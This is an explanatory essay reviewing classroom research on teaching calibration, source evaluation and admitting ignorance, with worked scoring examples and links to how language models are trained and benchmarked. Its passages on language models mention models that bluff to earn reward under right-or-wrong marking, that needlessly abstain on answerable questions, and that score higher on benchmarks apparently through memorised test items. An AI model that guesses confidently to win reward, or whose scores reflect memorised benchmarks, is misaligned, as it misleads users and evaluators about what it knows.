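# What classroom research on teaching calibration and source evaluation offers the training of language models

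## What do calibration, source evaluation and admitting ignorance mean, and how are they measured?

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated student is correct on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Source evaluation means deciding how much to trust a claim by looking at who makes it. In lateral reading, one method that schools teach, students leave an unfamiliar web page and use other pages to find out who is behind it. Admitting ignorance, or abstention, means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

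Education researchers have spent about a century trying to teach calibration, source evaluation and admitting ignorance. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now want their models to have the same habits, because the models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Whether a teaching method appears to work depends heavily on how these habits are measured, because they are easy to fake. A student who reports the same middling confidence in every answer can score as perfectly calibrated, and one who distrusts every source will reject every hoax on a test.

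### Confidence

Suppose three students take the same ten-question quiz and get the same six questions right. Beside each answer, they write how likely they think it is to be correct. Ana writes 80% every time, and Ben writes 60%. Carla writes 90% beside her six right answers and 10% beside her four wrong ones.

Ana is overconfident, because her average confidence is 20 points above her share of right answers. Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he says 60% and gets 60% right. But we can't tell from Ben's confidence ratings which four answers to check, as we can from Carla's. Researchers call what Carla has discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

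The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reflects both qualities. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Ana has six gaps of 0.2 and four of 0.8, which gives 0.28. Ben has six gaps of 0.4 and four of 0.6, which gives 0.24. Carla's gaps are all 0.1, which gives 0.01.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how the score splits into three parts. The first depends only on the share of right answers, and is 0.24 for six out of ten. Poor calibration adds to that, and good discrimination subtracts from it. Ana's miscalibration adds 0.04. For Ben, both adjustments are zero. Carla's miscalibration adds 0.01, because her 90% should have been 100% and her 10% should have been zero, but her discrimination subtracts the whole 0.24.

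Fleming and Lau also describe a person, whom we can call Dora, who gets 60% of answers right and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her Brier score is 0.26, worse than Ben's, even though her confidence is always higher when she is right. Anyone who knows this pattern can read her "80%" as "wrong", but Ben's ratings can't be reinterpreted this way. The difference matters for any course that claims to improve calibration. If Ana merely learns that she usually gets six out of ten right, her score improves from 0.28 to 0.24, but she is no better at spotting her mistakes.

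Much of the work on language models uses a different measure, expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten bins and also reports a measure of discrimination, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

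| Student | Confidence when right / wrong | Average confidence minus share right | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% / 80% | +20 points | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 90% / 10% | −2 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Dora | 90% / 80% | +26 points | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1 |

Expected calibration error alone ranks Ben above Carla, which is the wrong order if the aim is to know when to trust an answer. AUROC ignores the size of the gaps between confidence ratings and depends only on their order, so it gives Dora and Carla the same score. Some psychologists instead measure discrimination, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* defines as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. Carla scores 80 points on this measure and Dora scores 10.

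Comparing discrimination across tests can also mislead. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will usually seem better at it on an easy task than on a hard one. Someone who guesses every answer, for example, cannot tell which guesses were right. So if a course teaches both chemistry and self-assessment, better discrimination at the end may come from having learned more chemistry.

Classroom studies often don't collect a number for each answer. *Reflection on exam grades to improve calibration of secondary school students* (Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers in schools commonly ask for one estimate of the whole exam, such as the expected grade. They then compute the absolute gap between estimate and grade, and often a signed gap called the bias index, which shows over- or underconfidence. Signed gaps can cancel out when averaged across students. If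 one student guesses two grades too high and another two grades too low, their average bias is zero even though both are badly off. Timing also matters, because students who estimate before the exam can blame a miss on unexpected questions, while students who estimate afterwards have at least seen the questions. One number per exam cannot measure discrimination at all, so much of the classroom literature is relevant only to the problem that Ana has.

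Any scheme that scores stated confidence must also reward honest reporting. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, people get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. Suppose Ben has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. His expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 if he reports 60%, 0.28 if he reports 80% and 0.40 if he claims certainty. If the score were instead the unsquared gap between his stated confidence and the outcome, he would average 0.48 by reporting 60% and 0.40 by claiming certainty, so his best policy would be to claim certainty.

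### Abstention and trust

The number of times somebody says "I don't know" means little unless we also know what they could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) accounts for this when testing language models. It counts both correct answers and correct abstentions towards accuracy, and its hallucination rate covers cases where the model answered but should have abstained. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a language model.) One of its tests has 100 items that all call for abstention, so a program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would get full marks.

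A second test in the paper mixes in questions that the model can answer, so it also measures needless abstention. When instructed to abstain where appropriate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that have since been replaced, had a hallucination rate of zero but needlessly abstained on 10% of the answerable questions. A low hallucination rate therefore needs to be reported alongside the rate of needless abstention. With students, the number of questions left blank also depends on how the exam marks blanks.

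The same difficulty arises in research on source evaluation and misinformation. In many studies, researchers show people false headlines, teach them something, and check whether belief in the false headlines falls. Suppose it falls from 40% to 30%, but belief in true headlines also falls, from 70% to 60%. Discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones, is 30 points both before and after the lesson. The lesson has produced general suspicion, meaning lower belief in true and false items alike, but it would look like a success if the researchers measured only belief in false headlines.

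In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue that studies should show a mix of true and false items and treat discernment as the main outcome. They re-analysed data from seven recent studies and found that some lessons and warnings significantly lowered belief in false content, or sharing of it, but had no effect on discernment.

Teaching general suspicion may increase readers' mistakes, because people see far more true news than false. If a reader with the belief rates above sees 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, they make 31 mistakes before the lesson, rejecting 27 true headlines and accepting 4 false ones. After the lesson they make 39, rejecting 36 true headlines and accepting 3 false ones.

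A lesson can improve discernment and still leave people more credulous about falsehoods, if it raises belief in both true and false headlines but raises it more for the true ones. Guay and colleagues want researchers to report belief in true headlines and belief in false headlines separately, as well as discernment, and to say in advance if they consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. That seems right. Someone trying to stop a dangerous medical hoax from spreading could reasonably accept some loss of trust in true stories, provided they say so before seeing the results.

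### Gains on the test, and gains beyond it

Transfer happens when people apply what they learned to tasks that differ from those they were taught. It is near if the tasks are similar and far if they are not. Suppose a student practises giving a percentage confidence for each answer on French vocabulary quizzes. The student shows near transfer if the percentages also match how often the answers are right on a German vocabulary quiz, and far transfer if, a year later, the student judges sensibly how confident to be in a rumour at work. The line between near and far transfer is blurry. *When and where do we apply what we learn? (2002)* lists nine dimensions along which transfer can vary and attributes the long dispute over far transfer to researchers comparing unlike cases. It also warns against reducing far transfer to a single number.

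Koretz (2008) uses a vocabulary test in *Measuring Up* to show why new tasks are needed. An employer wants interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 well-chosen words. Before the test, somebody teaches the applicants those 40 words. Nearly everyone now scores high, and the scores no longer show who has the larger vocabulary. The words were a sample of many thousands, and after the lesson, knowing them no longer indicated how many of the others an applicant knew. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the ability that the test is meant to measure.

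Koretz distinguishes two ways honest teaching can inflate a score. Teachers can spend more time on topics that are on the test and less on important topics that are not. Their students then know the tested material but know less of the rest. Teachers can also coach students in features of the test itself, such as how to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The score then exaggerates even what students know about the tested material.

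The same thing can easily happen with confidence. Suppose Ben used to write 80% like Ana, and weeks of marked quizzes taught him to write 60%. He gets 60% of the answers right on that kind of quiz, so his calibration there is now perfect. On an easier test where he gets nine out of ten right, the same 60% leaves him 30 points underconfident. His gain on the taught quiz would look identical if he had learned to weigh each answer properly, so only a test that the course did not prepare him for can show whether he learned that or just to write 60%. Slides from the World Bank compare this check to opinion polling, where if one poll is accurate, other polls of the same electorate should give similar results.

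Education researchers usually state the size of a gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the taught group's average score minus a comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points and the taught group averages 4 points more, the effect size is 0.2. For decades researchers called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these benchmarks badly fit the results of field trials in education.

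Kraft found a median effect size of 0.10 across 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials with standardised achievement tests, and proposes calling effects of 0.20 or more large. One intensive tutoring programme reached 0.23, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th. A later paper, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023), reports that 36% of such effects fall below 0.05.

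Kraft also notes that researchers often find effects two to four times as large on tests they design themselves, or align closely with their own teaching, as on broad state tests. These figures concern school achievement, and the ratio may differ for confidence or scepticism. They are still a good reason to doubt a reported effect of 0.6 on a quiz that the study's designers wrote.

### How developers make a language model

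A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, including text about things that its training data barely covered. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pre-training generates errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

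Post-training then makes the base model useful. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and has its weights adjusted towards answers that receive higher rewards. The reward may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues describe the standard version of that check, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" receives the same reward as a wrong guess.

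Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark scores also determine which models get attention. According to Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, benchmark rankings now influence purchasing, investment and government decisions.

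Researchers have drawn several comparisons between testing language models and testing students. Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs on a hard exam, since in both cases a guess has some chance of earning a mark and a blank answer has none. They add that people also learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, whereas developers judge models mainly by exams. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) applies educational measurement theory and treats its scores as evidence of performance on the tasks, not of underlying competence.

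Song and colleagues take up Koretz's problem of the intercepted applicants, which arises for language models because benchmark questions, or paraphrases of them, easily get into training text. They tested for this with 100 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a copy of the model passed each question on in full to a second copy, which answered it. In the other, several copies first deleted parts of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material. Damaged questions should not be easier than intact ones, yet many models scored higher on some of the damaged versions. Song and colleagues read this as a sign that the fragments triggered memories of the benchmark. The result is suggestive, but scores on 100 questions can vary a lot by chance, and seeing several rewordings of a question might help even a model that had never seen the benchmark.

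*Position* (2025) disputes the comparison with exams and urges researchers to stop judging AI with tests made for people. It argues that a test score means something for people because researchers have checked, on people, which answers go together and what they predict. In a language model, the answers may be related differently. The paper points to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compared the model's results on university and law school admission tests with those of human candidates. By early 2026, the leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the report warns that results on such tests do not reliably predict performance in real use.

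Some measures transfer from students to models better than others. The Brier score needs only a stated confidence and an answer marked right or wrong, so it works about as well for a model as for a student. A test of telling true headlines from false ones is less reliable for a model, which may have seen both the headlines and their fact-checks in pre-training.

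## Can practice and feedback teach people how sure they should be?

Practice with feedback usually makes people less overconfident on questions like the ones they practised. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell which of their answers are wrong. Psychologists have tried this training with trivia questions in laboratories, exams in university courses and forecasts of world events. The gains are generally smaller in classrooms than in laboratories.

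### Laboratory training

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put people through 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. For each question, people picked one of two answers and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After each session, they received a graph of their stated confidence against their share of right answers, along with their Brier score and other measures, and discussed the results with an experimenter for five or ten minutes. The experimenters never revealed which answers were correct, so nobody could improve by learning the answers.

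Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment showed the same pattern with only three sessions. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. About a third of the people seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

The speed of the gain suggests that people learned to lower their numbers overall. One graph is enough to show someone that their numbers are too high, but it is hard to see how it could teach them which of 200 answers to doubt. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, report that the 1980 feedback had no effect on discrimination.

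For a follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invited their trainees back three months to a year later to answer 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. They compared 15 trainees with 12 untrained people, whom they found through the state employment office, and with eight experts on probability judgment, including themselves.

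On average, the untrained people were 6 points overconfident, the trainees were 3 points underconfident, and the experts were 7 points underconfident, apparently because they were so determined to avoid the overconfidence they had been studying. Untrained people claimed certainty for 22% of their answers and were wrong on 15% of those. The trainees claimed certainty less than half as often and were wrong on only 4% of those answers. These results suggest that the training worked and that its effect lasted.

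But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also sorted the questions into easy and hard ones, by how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, so ideally their confidence would also have been about 23 points higher on the easy ones. The trainees' confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy did. The figure was 37% for untrained people, which was not significantly different, and 60% for the experts. So months after their training, the trainees were no better than untrained people at noticing that a question was hard.

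Nearly everybody is overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Because of this hard-easy effect, any group will look well calibrated on a test of the right difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trainees would look best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, which was close to their scores both in training and on the follow-up. They admitted that the trainees might be no better calibrated than the others, and might just have been lucky in the difficulty of the test. Ben, the imaginary student who learned to write 60% beside every answer, would also look well calibrated on a test where he got about 60% right.

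Stone and Opel tried to separate learning about one's confidence from learning about the subject. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 psychology students who knew little about art history, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group received a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, mostly about avoiding extreme numbers. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history. A third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides, half easy and half hard.

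| Group | Overconfidence on hard slides, before → after | Overconfidence on easy slides, before → after | Hard slides judged correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on confidence | 19 → 11 points | 4 → −2 points | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 points | 4 → 11 points | 57% → 71% |
| Neither | 19 → 17 points | 5 → 2 points | 58% → 60% |

Feedback cut overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides and by 6 on the easy ones, where people had been only slightly overconfident. We would expect roughly this pattern if people had lowered all their estimates by a similar amount. Feedback didn't improve their discrimination. The lecture did, but it also made people more confident, and they ended up more overconfident on the easy slides than they had been at the start.

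Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities that need separate training. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it might seem, because they measured discrimination by how well people's probabilities separated later artworks from earlier ones. A lecture on telling Renaissance art from medieval art will improve that score whether or not it makes people better at spotting their own mistakes.

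If feedback works mainly by prompting people to lower their numbers, a method without that prompt should fail. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) had people sort questions into piles by how sure they felt, and only afterwards put a probability on each pile. This was meant to make people compare their knowledge of different questions before thinking about numbers. Apart from a few small improvements, the results were indistinguishable from those of other studies. Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that the few successful methods, including feedback, had worked by suggesting how the numbers should change, and had not improved people's feeling for how much they knew. One failed alternative can't prove this, but the result fits the follow-up of the 1980 trainees.

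It would also explain why training tends to help only in the subject where people learned it. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges instead of probabilities. For questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses, each student gave a low and a high number and had to be 80% sure the truth lay between them. About 25 students then received feedback on their results and advice to give wider ranges. Before the feedback, only 42% of their ranges contained the right answer. Afterwards, 59% did on new general-knowledge questions, while the other students did not improve.

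When the students then answered questions about petroleum engineering in the same format, about 50% of the trained students' ranges contained the truth, nearly the same as for the untrained students. Babadimas and colleagues note that 50% is still better than the 42% that the trained students began with, and suggest that perhaps half of the gain carried over. The comparison with the untrained students seems the better guide, but it is also imperfect because 72% of the untrained students had already taken a course that taught calibration, against 40% of the trained students. With so few people, a modest amount of transfer could have gone unnoticed, though full transfer is unlikely.

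### University courses

The grades students get in ordinary courses are a kind of feedback, but on their own they do little to teach students how sure they should be. In *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident* (Foster, Was and colleagues, 2017), students in one class predicted their scores on 13 exams, and their predictions were no more accurate by the end than at the start.

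Foster and colleagues suggest that students may make too little use of what they know about their earlier scores. They may base their predictions on their hopes instead. In three studies of real courses, *Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* (2016) found that students' predictions leaned heavily towards the grades they wanted, which were often much higher than the grades they got. This was true both more than a week before the exam and immediately after it, when students had seen every question, and it persisted across the four exams of a semester. If a student hoping for an A treats each disappointing grade as an exception, taking more exams won't correct the student's predictions.

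More specific feedback may help. In one upper-level undergraduate course, a lecturer taught students about overconfidence and rewarded accurate predictions. Across two terms with 90 students in total, overconfidence fell between the first and second exams only in the term when students received feedback on both their scores and their predictions. The comparison is weak because each term had a different class. *Enhanced monitoring accuracy and test performance* (Händel, Harder and Dresel, 2020) lists this study among several course studies that lacked an appropriate control group.

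The reward probably did not cause the improvement, because the improvement was absent only in the term without feedback, and Händel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which extra credit for accurate judgments had no effect. Certainty-based marking gives students a much stronger reason to care about judging their certainty accurately, because confident errors lose them marks in the exam itself.

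Händel and colleagues also offer some reasons why course studies so often fail. When students make only one prediction before the exam, they have little to base it on except their general opinion of themselves, and it can't help them decide what to study next. In many studies, students never learn how accurate their judgments were.

Another complication is that anyone who practises judging their answers also practises the answers. In *Repeated Testing Sessions and Scholastic Aptitude in College Students' Metacognitive Accuracy* (2007), students took repeated memory tests without feedback. According to Händel and colleagues, those who practised the vocabulary overestimated themselves less than those who didn't, but also practising predictions brought no further benefit. Students with high scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, adjusted their predictions more effectively than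 students with low scores, so practice without feedback may mostly help the students who need it least.

Händel and colleagues designed their own course to separate the two kinds of practice. Over a 13-week term, 209 trainee teachers at a German university attended the same psychology lectures. One group of 47 took only a first test and the final exam. Another 54 also sat three mock exams and found out which of their answers were right. The other 108 sat the same mock exams, but after each answer they also marked whether they thought it was correct. A week later, they received a sheet that flagged each misjudged answer as overconfident or underconfident. This group also had a lesson at the start of term on the dangers of overconfidence. All 36 questions on the final exam were new.

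| Final exam | First test and final only | Mock exams | Mock exams with judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| Overconfidence | 13 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Answers misjudged | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| Right answers recognised as right | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 40% | 39% | 48% |

The mock exams alone produced most of the drop in misjudged answers. The judgment training then removed nearly all of the remaining overconfidence, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The training was also associated with better exam results, perhaps because students who noticed gaps in their knowledge filled them.

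This is the best evidence from a real course that training can do more than lower everyone's confidence. Compared with the students who only sat mock exams, the trained students recognised 9 points more of their wrong answers and 3 points fewer of their right ones, and only the first difference was statistically significant. If they had just become less confident about every answer, we would expect the two differences to be closer in size. But the improvement is small, with 28% of answers misjudged instead of 30%. The trained students also knew the material better, which by itself can make mistakes easier to notice. The students had also chosen their groups by timetable, although they didn't know that the courses would differ.

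Trained students began the term 15 points overconfident and became underconfident on the second and third mock exams, but by the final exam their confidence nearly matched their scores. The 1980 experts had also overcorrected. The opening lesson had warned only about overconfidence, whereas the feedback sheets flagged both kinds of error, so the sheets may have helped students correct their underconfidence. The study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the sheets. Only 62% of the trained students said they had studied the feedback on their judgments, compared with 90% for the feedback on their answers.

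### The average over 35 studies

*Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving* (Janssen and Lazonder, 2024) combined 35 studies with 3,219 participants, from primary school children to adults. Participants solved problems, mostly in mathematics, science or reasoning, and judged how well they had done or would do. Each study compared a group that received some form of help with these judgments to a group that did not. On average, the help narrowed the gap between judgment and performance by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

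The studies tried quite different things, as the table shows. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each average.

| Type of help | Example | Studies | Average effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about strategy | Answering questions about how one is solving the problem | 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| Working on the whole task | Completing a partly solved problem | 9 | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.58 |
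| An outside standard | Seeing the right answer, or feedback on one's judgments | 11 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.54 |
| Procedural knowledge | Explaining the steps of a solution | 3 | 0.27 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| Training in self-monitoring | Learning to check each step of a solution | 4 | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| A mixture | Several of the above | 3 | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.24 |
| Changing when people judge | Judging after a delay, or more often | 2 | −0.40 | −0.52 to −0.29 |

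The differences between the first six rows were not statistically significant, so little can be concluded from their order. Feedback falls under "an outside standard", a type whose average is only just distinguishable from zero. The two most successful types direct people's attention to the problem itself. That makes sense if good judgments depend on people noticing the right things while working, such as a step they had to guess.

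Only the last row clearly differs from the rest, and it rests on two studies. In one, primary school children judged their mathematics after a delay. In the other, adults rated their confidence more often while solving logic puzzles. Both groups became less accurate than people who did neither, so merely asking people for their confidence repeatedly can be counterproductive. In the second study, frequent ratings seem to have made people rely more on their existing beliefs about their abilities and less on how the puzzle was going.

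A delay does help with some kinds of learning. Janssen and Lazonder cite an earlier meta-analysis in which it improved people's predictions of their memory for lists by 0.93 standard deviations. After a delay, people have to try to recall the item, and so find out whether they can. A later meta-analysis found no such benefit when people judged their understanding of a text. A method that works well for one kind of schoolwork can evidently be useless or harmful for another.

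Gains were much larger in the six laboratory studies, which averaged 0.65, than in the 26 classroom studies, which averaged 0.16. Janssen and Lazonder counted adults working online as a classroom setting, so the lower figure doesn't come entirely from schools, but it is still the more relevant one for a teacher. Secondary school students gained only 0.12, compared with 0.45 for primary school children and 0.31 for adults, possibly because motivation often drops in adolescence, though the differences between age groups were not significant overall. People also gained more when they judged an answer they had just given (0.30) than when they predicted how they would do later (0.15), which may partly explain the trouble with exam predictions.

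The effects also vary a lot between programmes. Janssen and Lazonder estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.28 around the average of 0.25. If they follow a bell curve, nearly one programme in five makes people's judgments worse. All of these studies measured the gap between judgment and performance, so the average gain doesn't show how much anyone's discrimination improved.

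### Why good feedback can fail

People expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes little or no difference to memory. They also tend to ignore things that do matter. If they know they will study one word once and another twice, they often predict that they are equally likely to remember both. These errors are convenient for testing feedback because researchers know exactly what people are getting wrong and can tell them.

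Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) did this in four experiments in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*. (JOLs, or judgments of learning, are predictions of what one will remember.) In the first, 156 students went through three rounds of studying 40 words, predicting their memory for each one and taking a test. After each round, one group saw the words sorted by print size and by number of study opportunities. Beside each word were the student's prediction and whether the student had recalled it, so the students had all the information they needed to discover the illusions.

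Students who received this feedback corrected neither illusion any better than students who received none. A second experiment, which tested words in alternating capitals instead of varying the number of study opportunities, also found no benefit. The third and fourth experiments added a written explanation of the illusions, including why large print might make a word feel easier to learn. In the third, this partly corrected the neglect of repeated study, but the improvement did not recur in the fourth. The print-size illusion did shrink over the rounds in three of the experiments, with or without feedback, so a little practice may have helped reduce it even though the explanations did not.

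Navarro-Báez and colleagues review earlier attempts that failed in a similar way. Researchers told people that print size would not affect their memory, but people kept using it to judge what they would remember. One reason may be that people regard themselves as the experts on their own minds, so a general statement from an experimenter is not very persuasive when a word feels easy to learn. The explanations in the 2026 experiments addressed this feeling directly but still had little effect.

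Earlier research also found that feedback on test results could improve people's general estimates, such as how much they would remember with one study method or another, but didn't change their predictions for individual words. This may be the most useful finding for interpreting the whole literature. People can learn, for instance, that they are usually too confident, and lower their numbers. Knowing this doesn't change how sure each answer feels, so it can't help them pick out the wrong ones. The 1980 trainees, who had learned to be less confident but not to recognise hard questions, fit this account well.

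It probably doesn't cover every case. Predicting how well you will remember a list of nouns is very different from judging an answer you have just worked out, and three rounds are not many. Händel's students had a whole term, judged answers that were in front of them, and got somewhat better at recognising their mistakes.

### Forecasting real events

Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are often very well calibrated. They make many similar judgments and soon find out whether they were right. Forecasters of world politics have a harder time, because their questions are all different and may take months to resolve.

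The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, randomly assigned some of its volunteer forecasters to a training course that took less than an hour. The course taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened, and averaging several estimates when they are available. In each of four years, the trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones. That would improve a score of 0.24 to between 0.21 and 0.23.

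This gain is modest but took few resources to produce, and in the first two years both calibration and discrimination improved. It is also hard to explain as score inflation, because nobody knew the answers when the forecasters made their predictions, so the course could not have taught those answers. However, the forecasters had volunteered for a contest that ranked them on accuracy, so they had more reason to try hard than most students filling in a confidence rating.

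The contents of the course may explain why discrimination improved here when it didn't in 1980. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees learned how far off their numbers were, whereas the forecasters learned a way to reach better numbers for each question. Somebody who looks up how often sitting presidents lose elections will become more confident about some forecasts and less confident about others, depending on what they find. Practice also mattered independently of the course, although people who make a lot of forecasts may be better at it for other reasons. The project did not establish which parts of the course caused the gain.

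## Does marking that penalises wrong guesses make students more honest about what they know?

Penalising wrong guesses can make students more honest about what they know, if examiners choose the marks so that students score best by being honest. The traditional penalty for wrong answers is too weak for this, because most students still do better by guessing. Certainty-based marking rewards honesty for students who simply want the highest average mark, and medical students in London have used it well. But their results come from exams that deducted marks for confident mistakes, and students may not stay honest when that penalty is removed.

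### The correction for guessing

On a test with five options per question, a student who knows nothing can expect to get a fifth of the answers right by guessing. Examiners have long tried to cancel this out with the formula R − W/(m − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and m the number of options. With five options, a student loses a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank.

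Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, show that the formula comes from assuming that students know some of the answers and guess blindly at the rest. Suppose a student knows the answers to 60 out of 100 five-option questions and guesses the other 40. On average, 8 of the guesses will be right, giving 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones. The formula gives 68 − 32/4 = 60, the number the student knew.

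The formula works less well for students who hold false beliefs. If a student knows 60 answers and is firmly mistaken about the other 40, the score is 50. The formula treats the mistakes as unlucky guesses and deducts 10 marks for lucky guesses the student never made.

Deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer on a five-option question does little to deter guessing. A blind guess gains one mark a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a mark otherwise, which averages zero. If the student can rule out one option, a guess gains 1/16 of a mark on average (1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4), and if they can rule out two, it gains 1/6. So anyone with a little knowledge should guess. Massengill and Shuford found that the penalty changes the best strategy only when all the options seem equally likely, and even then, skipping the question scores no better on average than guessing.

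They also describe a rule under which skipping a question can earn more than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong answer 0 and a blank 0.75, students should answer only when they are more than 75% sure. Researchers have since proposed similar thresholds for tests of language models. The drawback is that the examiner learns only whether the student was more than 75% sure.

Removing the printed options from a question doesn't stop students from guessing. As Massengill and Shuford point out, a student who can think of two possible answers faces much the same choice as one who reads them on the exam paper.

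### Marks that reward honest confidence

*Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) quotes the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in 1965, "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible." He was one of several researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States who had independently devised proper scoring rules, which give people their highest expected score when they report their confidence honestly.

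Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) brought these results together in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*. Under their procedures, students state how likely they think each option is to be correct. For questions with two options, Shuford and colleagues worked out exactly which marking systems are proper and gave a method for generating an almost unlimited number of them. They also adapted the approach to questions where students supply their own answers.

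A little algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. Suppose a student's true confidence in an answer is q, but the student writes p. The score, where lower is better, will be (1 − p)² if the answer is right and p² if it is wrong. On average, it will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The student can't change the first part by writing a different number. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. But overstating one's confidence by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, so students have a good reason not to bluff but hardly any reason to be precise.

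### Certainty-based marking in London

University College London (UCL) has used a simpler scheme since 1994. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, the scheme's designer, the physiologist Gardner-Medwin, explains that students choose a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A right answer earns that number of marks, and a wrong one gets 0, −2 or −6 respectively. The levels have numbers because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people.

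If a student's chance of being right is p, the average marks are

- p at level 1
- 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 at level 2
- 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 at level 3.

Level 2 overtakes level 1 when 4p − 2 = p, which gives p = 2/3. Level 3 overtakes level 2 when 9p − 6 = 4p − 2, which gives p = 4/5.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.3 |
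| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | **2.1** |

A level 1 answer can't lose marks, so students never gain by leaving a blank. They admit ignorance by choosing level 1.

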